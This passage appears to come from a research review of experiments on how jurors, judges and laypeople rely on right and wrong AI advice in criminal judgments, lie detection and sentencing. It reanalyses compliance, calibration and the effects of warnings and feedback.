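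The scale may explain much of this contrast. People who had not seen the advice rated defendants at about 19 when the witnesses pointed to innocence and at about 79 when they pointed to guilt. Right advice could therefore move them only about 20 points closer to the end of the scale, while wrong advice could move them about 80 points the other way. If "high" means 100 and "low" means 0, the advice-first group moved 11% to 16% of the way towards the AI's answer when the AI was right, and 11% to 12% when it was wrong. This is a rough calculation because participants may have taken "high" to mean 80 rather than 100. But the result is consistent with people adjusting a little towards the AI in every case and giving right advice hardly more weight than wrong advice.

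The witnesses affected the ratings far more than the AI did. Given the same AI assessment, the advice-first group gave ratings about 53 points higher when the witnesses pointed to guilt than when they pointed to innocence. Given the same witness statements, an assessment of "high" instead of "low" raised the ratings by about 11 points. The AI's errors therefore did little harm. Over all nine cases, people who had seen the advice gave judgments that were on average about 21 points from the end of the scale that the witnesses supported, compared with about 20 for people who had not.

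Few participants complied with wrong advice in this experiment either. In total, 59 people did so in at least one of the three incorrect cases (24.2% of the advice-first group and 21.1% of the judgment-first group). The compliance rate per case was under 8% if each of them complied once, and 23% if each complied all three times. Another 122 people, nearly half the sample, never gave the AI's wrong answer but answered "medium" at least once.

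While the AI's assessment was on the screen, only about 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues take this to mean that wrong advice had lowered the judgment-first group's accuracy to that of the advice-first group. The second experiment cannot confirm that, because the judgment-first group gave its earlier answers on the 0 to 100 scale and its later ones in three levels. Being right in all three cases is also a demanding test, since someone who is right in two thirds of such cases will pass it only about 30% of the time.

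Neither experiment measured calibrated reliance, because the researchers analysed compliance only in the cases where the AI was wrong. Other researchers may be able to calculate it from the public data, but the first experiment's published results allow only a rough estimate. When the AI is right, anyone who judges the case correctly gives the same answer as the AI. In the advice-first group, 63.2% of people judged both cases where the AI was right correctly, so the group's own judgments matched correct advice between 63% and 82% of the time. Only 20% of the group complied with the wrong advice. This gap of at least 43 points does not show that they knew when to believe the AI, because people who ignored it and read the witness statements would show a gap too.

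Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the cases obvious, reasoning that the problem is serious if people follow errors they could easily catch. But obvious cases also make errors easier to reject, and the researchers accept that more ambiguous statements would probably have raised compliance. The experiments therefore likely underestimate compliance in a contested trial. Staff in Catalonia follow RisCanvi, the system the experiments imitated, far more often than the participants followed the simulated AI.

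The participants were also laypeople, which suits a study of jurors better than a study of prison officials. The researchers cite work by Green and Chen as evidence that laypeople and professionals behave alike in such tasks. The volunteers' verdicts had no real consequences, so they may have read less carefully than jurors would, or felt freer to disagree with the AI. They also decided alone. In a jury room, a juror who notices that seven witnesses contradict the AI can tell the others, but a juror impressed by the AI can also persuade them to follow it.

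### Judging before seeing the advice

Research on other tasks had suggested that judging before seeing the AI's advice would help. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which participants looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish so that they could replace the dish with a similar one containing less. When the AI was wrong, people who answered first performed better and complied less than people who saw the suggestion first, though both groups still showed some automation bias. The proposed explanation is that having to answer makes people think the problem through when they might otherwise accept the suggestion. Psychologists call a step with this purpose a *cognitive forcing function*.

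Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to estimate how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who gave their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it.

The mock-jury experiments are less encouraging. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen its advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had. This large difference shows that the advice influenced people, but not that answering first protected them. Testing that requires comparing the answers both groups gave after seeing the AI's assessment. In the first experiment, 43.2% of the judgment-first group were right at that point, compared with 34.2% of the advice-first group. The published counts give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 6.5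 points to a gain of about 25, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. In the second experiment, the difference was under two points, with an interval from about −9.5 to 13. The judgment-first group complied slightly less in both experiments, but chance could easily produce differences that small.

The reanalysis of the rearrest experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton also found mixed effects of judging before seeing the AI's advice. The order can therefore matter, but the benefit of judging first seems to vary by task. People can still abandon an answer they reached on their own, as at least 17 of the 49 who started out right did in the first mock-jury experiment.

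This weakens a proposal in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*. Under the proposal, a practitioner would forecast whether an offender will reoffend, using much the same information as a machine learning model, and only then see the model's output. The aim is to catch people whom the model wrongly flags as high risk before the police act on its forecast. An independent first forecast would at least reveal when the practitioner and the model disagree, but the practitioner might not stand by it after seeing the model's output.

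Agudo and colleagues therefore propose that the person who has seen the AI's advice should not make the final decision. A human would decide first, the AI would give a second opinion that may point out a mistake, and an outside auditor or a committee would examine any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement. Its main advantage is that the auditor could see what the first person thought before the AI influenced them.

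### An algorithm that always contradicts the witnesses

Presenting a single case with one wrong AI verdict is the simplest way to test how much an AI can influence a juror. The doctoral thesis *Influencia de los algoritmos de inteligencia artificial en las decisiones humanas* (Álvarez Lafuente, 2025) used this design in three experiments, in which a fictitious algorithm always contradicted the witnesses. Helena Matute supervised the thesis and co-authored the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, so the two sets of results do not come from independent research groups.

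Both sets of experiments also drew on the same bank of witness statements. To check the statements, Álvarez Lafuente asked 60 people whether each pointed to innocence or guilt. On average, 86% read the homicide statements as he had intended, compared with 80% for trespassing and 77% for threats. He then used the threats case for all three experiments because it offered seven solid statements on each side. He therefore judged the algorithm "wrong" based on statements that more than a fifth of readers had understood the other way.

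In the first of these experiments, 62 psychology students at the University of Deusto read seven statements and rated the defendant's guilt from 0 to 10. For one group, all the statements pointed to innocence; for the other, they all pointed to guilt. The students then read an explanation of AI algorithms, a news story about COMPAS and the algorithm's verdict, and rated the defendant again. Before the verdict, the average rating was 4.0 in the innocence group and 6.9 in the guilt group. Afterwards, both groups' ratings moved towards the algorithm's verdict, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

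Álvarez Lafuente stresses that a one-sentence verdict offset seven witness statements, but the statements had not moved the students very far. Relative to the scale, the gap of 2.9 points out of 10 is about half the gap in the second experiment by Agudo and colleagues among people who had not yet seen any advice. The question also reminded students that witness statements alone are not enough to send someone to prison. When the evidence leaves people this unsure, even a modest shift towards the algorithm can close the gap.

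It is also unclear how much the word "algorithm" contributed, because no group received the same contrary verdict from a person and no group answered twice without receiving a verdict. Students who are asked the same question again after reading one new piece of information may also assume they are supposed to change their answer.

The next experiment tested a warning, an idea Álvarez Lafuente took from research on medical decisions. This time 111 students saw the witness statements and the algorithm's verdict, in either order, before first rating the defendant. They then read a warning that algorithms are not completely reliable and that many make errors. The warning's example was COMPAS, which had rated Latino and African American prisoners more negatively than white ones. The students then rated the defendant again.

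The warning moved students back towards innocence if they had read statements pointing to innocence and a verdict of guilt. It hardly changed the ratings of students who had read statements pointing to guilt and a verdict of innocence. Álvarez Lafuente suggests that people are reluctant to call someone guilty just because an algorithm's verdict of innocence might be mistaken. A simpler possible explanation is that the warning's example was an algorithm that had been too harsh on some people, which is a reason to doubt a verdict of guilt but not one of innocence. A warning about dangerous people whom an algorithm had rated as low risk might have had the opposite effect.

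The last experiment varied the order of the information and asked participants for a rating at every stage. The participants were again students. Their stated total is 148, but the sizes of the four groups add up to 151. Two groups read the witness statements before the algorithm's verdict, and the other two read the verdict first. By contrast, all participants in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues read the witness statements at the start, and only the timing of their own judgment varied.

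The order made little difference. Once students had seen both the statements and the verdict, the four groups gave similar ratings near the middle of the scale. The change from the first rating to the second was statistically significant only in the two groups where the witnesses pointed to guilt and the algorithm to innocence. The warning significantly changed ratings in only one group, which had read statements pointing to innocence and then a verdict of guilt. After the warning, ratings still did not differ significantly between the groups, although they had in the previous experiment. The evidence that a warning makes people rely on the witnesses again is therefore weak.

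Álvarez Lafuente concludes that the students gave the algorithm's verdict about as much weight as the witnesses' statements. Each group had only 30 to 44 students, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the two had equal weight. Because the algorithm was never right, these experiments can't show whether people match their reliance to an algorithm's accuracy, and a warning that made people reject every algorithm, however accurate, would have looked like a success.

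### A judge and an AI that disagree

If a contrary verdict sways jurors, the reason may be that it comes from an AI or just that its source seems knowledgeable. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) compared an AI with a human judge in two online experiments in Japan, where lay judges decide both the verdict and the sentence together with professional judges. Participants acted as lay judges and chose a sentence, on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison), for a defendant who had killed a relative.

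Participants learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law had received the same information about the case and reached opposite conclusions. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence, while for the other half the recommendations were reversed. If people defer more to judges than to AI, they should choose harsher sentences when the judge recommends prison.

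Watamura and colleagues also varied how much sympathy the defendant deserved. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die or because he resented being pressed to leave the house. The researchers expected people to side with the judge in the sympathetic cases, since many people believe an AI cannot weigh emotional and moral circumstances.

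Participants were much more lenient towards the sympathetic defendants, with average ratings of 3.4 against 5.2 in the first experiment and 3.6 against 6.0 in the second. Swapping the recommendations made no statistically significant difference in either experiment, with or without mitigating circumstances.

A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small or too noisy to detect a difference. In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, Xie (2026) therefore reanalysed the data to test whether they ruled out a difference large enough to matter. Xie set the limit at 0.2 standard deviations, just under half a point on the sentencing scale. In the first experiment, sentences were 0.04 points harsher when the judge recommended prison than when the AI did, and the data were precise enough to rule out a difference beyond the limit in either direction. In the second,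 sentences were 0.24 points harsher when the AI recommended prison, and the test narrowly failed to rule out a difference beyond the limit (p = 0.051). The first experiment is therefore good evidence that it hardly mattered whether the judge or the AI recommended prison, while the second leaves open a small preference for the AI. For comparison, mitigating circumstances lowered the ratings by 1.8 and 2.4 points.

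Other research has found a preference for human advice. Watamura and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayashi and others in which people acting as jurors in a robbery and homicide case deferred to sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, but deferred more to the experts when the experts asked for a heavier sentence. Watamura and colleagues suggest that showing two conflicting recommendations side by side may have removed this preference in their own study, or that people have grown used to systems like ChatGPT.

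More than half of the 3,466 people who completed the two Japanese experiments failed at least one of three simple questions about what they had read, and the main analyses excluded them. Including them did not change the finding about the judge and the AI. But the high failure rate suggests that people answering an online survey for shopping points pay less attention than lay judges, who must defend their opinions to colleagues.

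The experiments also had no right answer, because either sentence could be defended, so they cannot show whether people followed good advice more than bad. Watamura and colleagues interpret their results as equal deference to the judge and the AI, but the same results would have appeared if participants had ignored both recommendations and responded only to the facts of the killing. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed groups that received a recommendation from only the judge or only the AI. A group that received no recommendation would not have been enough, because two opposite recommendations of equal weight could cancel out.

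## Experiments that change how accurate the AI is

Researchers could test directly whether accuracy makes jurors comply by giving some jurors an AI that is right in 60% of cases and others one that is right in 90%, with the same case files. They would report compliance separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, and include a group that sees no advice to measure how often jurors agree with each system anyway. Jurors who ignore the AI and are right in 80% of cases would agree with the weaker system 56% of the time and the stronger one 74% of the time, so only a difference larger than 18 points would show that jurors respond to the AI's accuracy.

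Searches that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied an AI's accuracy when people were judging guilt. In the closest experiments, Agudo and colleagues gave every participant an AI with the same error rate. But researchers have varied an AI's accuracy in two related tasks, estimating a jail term and deciding whether someone is lying.

### Jail terms with a better or worse adviser

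In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI, which differed in accuracy (higher or lower) and in whether they explained their advice in a human-like way.

Participants trusted the accurate model significantly more. Their self-reported trust in it rose over the series of cases, and their behavioural trust (how far they acted on its advice) did not decline. Human-like explanations increased trust in the accurate model but had no general effect on trust.

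The rise in trust over time suggests that participants were judging the advice as they went along. A figure stated at the start could have raised trust from the first case, but it would not explain why trust kept growing. People can judge advice about jail terms to some extent even without outcome feedback, because almost anyone would find ten years for a minor theft absurd. However, they do this by checking whether the advice agrees with their own views, so they would also trust an adviser that shared their misconceptions about sentencing.

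*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), a longer article, uses the same design and adds a replication. Participants estimated each jail term without advice and then again with it. Researchers can therefore measure what fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice a person moves. Measured this way, reliance on an accurate model is not higher merely because its advice is close to what people already thought.

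People trusted and relied on the accurate model significantly more, and the replication gave similar results. This is the clearest evidence from a criminal task that people follow a more accurate system more. However, the result compares systems, so it doesn't show whether people noticed which recommendations were bad.

The same limit applies to the finding on explanations. Human-like explanations increased reliance only on the accurate model, which widened the gap in reliance between the two models, as calibrated reliance requires. But an explanation that makes people follow an accurate model more may also make them follow its occasional errors.

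Kahr and colleagues also found that people's trust in the AI during earlier cases correlated with their trust in later ones, as did the trust they had accumulated over all earlier cases. Trust also predicted later reliance, and reliance predicted later trust, which the researchers interpret as each influencing the other. Stable differences between people could produce much of the same pattern, since someone inclined to trust computers will probably report more trust and follow more advice in every case. A stronger test would change people's trust at a chosen point and measure their trust and reliance afterward.

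### Early and late errors

An experiment on the timing of errors comes close to that test. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 participants evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm that made an error either early or late in the series. Self-reported trust fell significantly after errors at either point and recovered rapidly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

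The researchers suggest that people build trust while a system performs well and then tolerate an occasional mistake. Some of this tolerance is justified. If a user starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, like the juror in the earlier example of learning from outcomes, and the AI is right twice and then wrong, the user's average estimate of its accuracy should fall from 75% to 60%. If the error comes after eleven correct cases, the estimate should fall only from 92% to 86%.

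The rapid recovery after a late error is harder to justify this way. The first user needs three more correct cases to get back to 75%, but the second needs twelve to get back to 92%, and fewer than twelve of the 14 cases remain after a late error. Participants whose trust recovered fully after a late error were probably dismissing it as a one-off. Their trust may instead have stayed a few points lower, a difference the experiment was too small to detect.

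After late errors, people reported less trust in the AI but kept using its advice about as much as before. A court that surveyed its staff after a conspicuous mistake might therefore wrongly conclude that they had become more careful.

In the mock-jury experiments, the AI was always right in the first case. If early errors reduce reliance more than late ones, jurors might have followed the AI even less often had its first answer been wrong, but only if they recognised the mistake. Mistakes were easy enough to recognise when all the witnesses contradicted the AI.

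*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, combines these legal experiments with two studies of logistics. One was a delivery-planning task in which the AI's performance changed over four sessions in two weeks. The other was a set of interviews with professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. The thesis concludes that an AI's performance is a key factor in trust, but that people do not always adapt well when that performance changes. Some first experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary overreliance or underreliance. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which was not always appropriate.

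This is a reason for caution about experienced users in criminal justice. A risk tool can become less accurate when the law or the population it assesses changes, and officials who learned to rely on it when it was more accurate may be slow to notice.

### A lie detector that is right 54% or 89% of the time

Judges and jurors often have to decide whether someone is telling the truth, and most people are bad at it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, cite meta-analyses in which laypeople did no better than chance and police officers did not do significantly better than laypeople. Computer analysis of wording can do better, and one system they cite correctly classified about 72% of statements from trial hearings.

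In their own experiment, 373 people recruited online acted as judges and read ten statements, half true and half deceptive. The writers described having surgery, being in a car accident, causing one, or missing a deadline at work. Each statement came with a reason why the writer might have lied, such as a larger insurance payment.

A fictitious AI gave its verdict on a slider from −50 to +50. Negative values meant the statement was a lie, positive values meant it was true, and values further from zero meant the AI was more confident. Participants answered on an identical slider that started at zero.

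The researchers told one group that the AI was 54% accurate and the other that it was 89% accurate, and it was right at about those rates in the cases shown. The procedure they describe does not include telling participants whether their judgments were correct. People who can barely tell lies from truth also learn almost nothing about an AI's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. Any difference between the two groups therefore came mainly from the stated accuracy.

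Participants followed the more accurate AI more closely. On a 100-point scale, their ratings were on average 4.4 points closer to its verdicts than the other group's were, a small effect (0.24 standard deviations).

Participants moved ratings further towards "true" than towards "lie". When the AI called a statement a lie, they moved its rating towards "true" by 17.0 points with the accurate model and 21.8 with the weak one. When it called a statement true, they moved the rating towards "lie" by only 2.7 and 7.8 points. These shifts can be split into two tendencies. Both groups leaned towards believing the writer by about 7 points, whatever the AI's verdict. They also moved away from the AI's verdict in either direction, by about 10 points with the accurate model and 15 with the weak one. The higher stated accuracy therefore reduced only the second tendency, by a third.

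Loconte and colleagues link that lean to *truth-default theory*, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. They add that falsely accusing someone has bad social consequences. They also say they did not find a full bias towards truth, because participants became more suspicious of statements the AI called true. But a constant lean of 7 points combined with a general pull towards the middle would produce this pattern.

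#### How strongly people should have responded

The researchers designed the slider to resemble a probability, so we can estimate how far participants should have moved. Suppose someone can't detect lies but knows that half the statements are true and that the AI is right 89% of the time. When the AI calls a statement true, that person should think it 89% likely to be true, which corresponds to +39 on the slider. When the AI calls it a lie, the right position is −39, a gap of 78 points. With the model that is right 54% of the time, the right positions are +4 and −4, a gap of 8 points.

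The actual gaps were much closer in size. If each of the AI's confidence levels is represented by its midpoint, the published averages imply gaps of just under 30 points for the accurate model and about 20 for the weak one between statements the model called true and those it called lies. On average, participants relied too little on the accurate model, answering as if it were right about 65% of the time when its stated accuracy was 89%, and too much on the weak one, which they treated as right about 60% of the time when its stated accuracy was 54%.

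This calculation treats the slider as a probability, but participants may have used it more loosely. People who dislike extreme answers would show a smaller gap than they should for the accurate model. But avoiding extreme answers would not explain why the gap for the weak model was more than twice what it should have been. The AI's own slider may explain that larger gap. It showed equally confident verdicts in both groups, and participants may have started from its position and then adjusted.

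Outside the experiment, it would be prudent to discount a stated accuracy somewhat. Loconte and colleagues report that automated lie detection was 60% to 90% accurate across studies and that the systems do not transfer well to new kinds of statement. A court told that a system is 89% accurate on insurance claims should expect it to be less accurate on alibis. In this experiment, however, the stated accuracy was correct for the cases participants saw.

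#### Confident predictions

Loconte and colleagues found that participants' ratings were further from the accurate model's when its confidence was high, especially when it called a statement a lie. They had predicted that people would stay closer to the model when it was confident.

Participants can end up further from the AI's rating even when they give its advice the same weight. For example, a participant who always moves the slider halfway from the middle to the AI's position ends up 2.5 points away from a prediction 5 points from the middle, but 22.5 points away from one 45 points from the middle. Participants' average ratings, which can be calculated from the published deviations, are a clearer measure of how much they followed the advice.

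| AI's confidence (midpoint) | AI says "lie", 54% model | AI says "lie", 89% model | AI says "true", 54% model | AI says "true", 89% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive (5) | +0.8 | +2.9 | +11.1 | +13.2 |
| Poorly confident (14.5) | +1.4 | −2.9 | +14.6 | +19.1 |
| Moderately confident (24.5) | −3.5 | −9.6 | +14.4 | +20.8 |
| Confident (34.5) | −7.3 | −9.3 | +22.4 | +26.1 |
| Very confident (45) | −5.5 | −18.6 | +22.4 | +29.9 |

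In every column, participants' ratings were further in the AI's direction when its confidence was highest than when it was lowest. Between those levels, the AI's own position shifted by 40 points, while participants' ratings shifted by 17 to 22 points with the accurate model and by 6 to 11 with the weak one. Confident verdicts therefore influenced people more than indecisive ones, and this effect was about twice as large with the accurate model.

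When the AI was very confident that a statement was a lie, most ratings also stayed on its side of the scale. Moving such a rating across the middle takes at least 40 points, and the median shift was 20 points with the accurate model and 31 with the weak one. People therefore complied with most of these judgments, even when the model was barely more accurate than chance.

When the researchers measured only the size of the deviations, not their direction, confidence made no clear difference with the accurate model. With the weak model, which was right 54% of the time, people deviated 8 to 11 points more from very confident predictions than from the others. This was sensible, since the model's accuracy didn't justify near certainty.

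The researchers also assigned the AI's displayed confidence at random, so a very confident prediction was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one from the same model. Participants could not know this, and with a well-designed real system they would be right to take confidence into account. The experiment therefore measured how people react to displayed confidence, but not whether they use it well when it indicates accuracy.

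#### Worse than the accurate AI alone

Loconte and colleagues measured performance with the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The accurate model scored 0.90 on its own, and the people it advised scored 0.76. The weak model scored 0.54, and the people it advised scored 0.57, which was not a significant improvement.

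An AUC of 0.76 does not mean that people were right in 76% of cases, and the share of correct verdicts could have been higher or lower. The article's discussion calls the figure accuracy, and *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026), a news report on the study, calls it a detection rate of 76%.

The AUC does support the researchers' conclusion that participants overturned some of the accurate model's verdicts rather than only softening them. If a person keeps each rating on the AI's side of the midpoint, a true statement that the AI called true will always rank above a lie that it called a lie. Given one true statement and one lie, an AI that is right 89% of the time judges both correctly with a probability of 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79. Someone who only changed the strength of the AI's verdicts therefore could not have had an AUC below 0.79. Participants scored slightly lower,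 although the confidence interval, from 0.73 to 0.79, almost reaches that limit.

The results give less evidence on whether people could tell the AI's errors from its correct verdicts. Loconte and colleagues report deviations by verdict and confidence, but not by whether the AI was right. People with no ability of their own to detect lies could at best have matched the weak model's score of 0.54. The group given that model scored 0.57, which suggests they may have recognised a few lies or a few of the model's mistakes. The evidence for this is slight, because the interval around 0.57 runs from 0.54 to 0.60.

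#### People who think they are better than the AI

After the task, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale where higher numbers favoured themselves. The average was 6.5 in the group with the weak model and 6.0 in the group with the accurate one, so raising the AI's accuracy by 35 percentage points lowered participants' opinion of their relative ability by about half a point. Both averages were above the point of equality. Even the group that knew the AI was right 89% of the time rated themselves slightly above it, although laypeople usually perform at chance on this task.

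This helps explain why they used the accurate model so little. People should follow an AI when it is more accurate than they are, and participants misjudged their own accuracy. Those who rated themselves more highly deviated further from the AI (correlation of 0.34). But they rated themselves after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Loconte and colleagues propose that future experiments tell people how poor humans are at detecting lies. If their explanation is right, that could improve decisions more than telling people more about the AI.

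The researchers excluded 52 of the 493 people they recruited because these people could not pick out the AI's accuracy from six options after a task that typically took 16 minutes. They excluded another 68 for other signs of inattention. When they included everyone in the analysis, the effect of accuracy remained but was weaker. The main result therefore describes people who had noticed and remembered the AI's accuracy, and a busy official who read it once in a training manual might respond to it less.

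Participants also received a flat payment and did not know what would happen to a writer they called a liar. Loconte and colleagues think people might resist confident accusations even more if they knew the consequences. Rewarding correct answers could have the opposite effect, by giving people a reason to use the better source.

Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier lie-detection study, by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), in which people also made a useful system less accurate. The machine learning model was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule its verdicts or adjust them within limits. That study did not vary what participants knew about the model's accuracy. Participants using the 89% model did much better than chance, but they did not match its accuracy even when told what it was.

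People may respond differently when they choose whether to consult the AI. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), some participants always saw a lie detector's prediction, some could ask for it and some had no AI. People were less willing to accuse others without the AI's support. Those who asked for a prediction were more likely to follow an accusation than those who saw one automatically. They may have asked because they already trusted the system, so the difference does not prove that choosing increases compliance. But experiments that show everyone the advice may underestimate how often officials who ask for it will follow it.

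## Experiments that tell or show people how accurate the AI is

In the lie-detection experiment, people knew whether the AI was right 54% or 89% of the time, but the difference changed their answers only slightly. A court can convey accuracy in other ways, such as telling staff how each case turned out, letting them practise on old cases, or showing how confident the system is in each recommendation. Any of these may change how often staff follow the AI when it is right, when it is wrong, or both.

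### Stating one figure

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans to predict whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit a crime within two years. Participants read each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record and made a prediction. They then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their own. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and repeated the figure with every prediction. They had built the program from the county's records to stand in for COMPAS, which is about as accurate.

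Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), and 340 of those changes were towards the program's answer. The researchers did not report compliance separately for right and wrong advice, but readers can calculate it from the reported totals.

| | Before seeing the advice | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program when it was right | 73% | 79% |
| Agreement with the program when it was wrong | 68% | 75% |
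| Participants' accuracy | 60.2% | 61.6% |

Agreement with the program rose by five points when it was right and by nearly seven when it was wrong. Either way, the advice removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Participants became slightly more accurate only because the program was right more often than wrong.

Participants would have gained more by always deferring to the program. It was right in about 64% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it, so deferring would have raised their accuracy to 68%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that participants may have read the program's modest stated accuracy as a hint not to take its advice seriously. The experiment can't test this, because every participant saw the figure.

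The researchers also report that participants changed their predictions more often when the program predicted no new offence (8.45% of the time) than when it predicted one (5.7%). But participants had disagreed far more often with predictions of no new offence, so they had more opportunities to change. Disagreements fell by a larger share when the program predicted an offence (26%, from 309 to 229) than when it did not (18%, from 1,149 to 939).

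*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) did include a group that was told nothing about the AI's accuracy. In a fictitious medical diagnosis task, 175 Spanish-speaking students classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on the 10 that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Of the other two groups, one read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the other that 80% were correct.

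Each sample had only two possible labels, so anyone who mislabelled a sample that the AI had also mislabelled gave the same answer as the AI. The samples with 60% dark cells make a useful comparison, because the majority was equally narrow but the AI was right.

| What participants read | Errors when the AI was wrong (40% dark) | Errors when the AI was right (60% dark) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
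| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 6% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |

People who read about a 20% error rate followed wrong advice 16 points less often than people who read nothing, but followed right advice only about two points less often. A court would want such a statement to have this effect. However, participants who doubted the AI could check its advice by looking at the cells, and a judge has no similar way to check a forecast of reoffending. The check was also easy, since people who worked without the AI in a later experiment made errors on only 4% to 13% of these narrow-majority samples.

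Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. Their data do not establish this, because the two groups that received a figure did not differ significantly. The only groups that differed significantly were those who read about the 20% error rate and those who read nothing, and they did so only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

The statement may have worked more as a reminder to check the advice than as information about accuracy. The students who had read no statement followed wrong advice most often, yet at the end they gave the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong. They estimated 22%, and the true rate was 17%. The groups that had been given a figure estimated 27% and 35%.

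If a reminder is enough, a general warning without an accuracy figure should also work, but the results are mixed. In a second experiment, with 198 people, Vicente and Matute warned half of them that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who were warned followed about 17% of the wrong advice, compared with about 30% for the others. The warning made no clear difference when the AI was right. In a third experiment, with 243 people, the difference in following wrong advice was not significant, at 32% with the warning and 35% without it. The warning in Álvarez Lafuente's mock-jury experiments also did not work reliably.

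### Telling people the outcome

In their second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after each prediction whether the defendant had in fact reoffended. They expected this feedback to make people follow the program more, but it had no detectable effect on how often people changed their predictions. The researchers also varied the order of the cases so that the program was mostly right or mostly wrong in the first 20. That made no detectable difference either, although Kahr and colleagues had found that early errors reduced reliance on legal advice.

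Participants in this study had little to learn from feedback, because they already knew that the program was right 68% of the time. They could have learned that they were less accurate than the program. But people who are right about 60% of the time get 30 of 50 cases right, compared with 34 for the program, and a difference of four cases is hard to notice without keeping count.

The study was also small, with 20 people in each feedback group. The researchers' third study had groups of the same size, and its margin of error for this kind of comparison was almost four percentage points. The feedback study could therefore have missed a rise in changed predictions from 7.6% to 11%. A null result from such small groups is too weak to support the conclusion by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues that people "do not have to learn (when) to trust machine advice".

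The third study tested whether money would make people use the advice. Paying 20 pence for each correct prediction and deducting 20 pence for each wrong one did not make participants change their answers more often, and neither had feedback. Participants paid to agree with the program changed about 14% to 16% of their predictions, roughly twice as many as people without an incentive. In the group that lost the most for wrongly departing from the advice, accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 61.6% without an incentive.

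One possible reason is that people misjudge their own accuracy. In another experiment on pretrial risk, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen found that even participants who saw an algorithm's risk estimate predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. Afterwards, participants could not effectively judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. As in the lie-detection experiment, people who overrate themselves may reject advice they should accept.

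Green and Chen also found that the algorithm's estimates led participants to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones. An average compliance rate can hide this, because people may more readily accept high estimates for one group of defendants and low estimates for another.

#### An adviser that is always wrong

Feedback had a large effect when advisers differed much more in accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the last question,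 it always disagreed with the student, and it was right for about half of the students.

Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second, which used a different group of students. The table shows how often students adopted the chatbot's answer to the last question.

| The chatbot's record on the first four questions | With feedback (123 students) | Without feedback (128 students) |
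|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Feedback made students follow the inaccurate chatbot less often, but they still followed it in most cases.

But feedback did not teach students which of the chatbot's answers to reject. The published figures imply that, on the last question, students with feedback accepted right advice 94% of the time if the chatbot had always been right, and only about half the time if it had always been wrong. Their acceptance of wrong advice fell less, from 96% to roughly 75%. On these estimates, this learned distrust made students reject more right advice than wrong advice. Each percentage is based on only about 16 to 24 students, so the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers'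 own analysis of changes in confidence found a similar pattern. Compared with students whose chatbot had always been right, those whose chatbot had always been wrong moved less towards right advice than towards wrong advice (p = 0.042).

Even without feedback, students rated the always-right chatbot as making fewer mistakes than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all three equally often. They seem to have noticed a difference in accuracy without acting on it, which a survey alone would not have shown.

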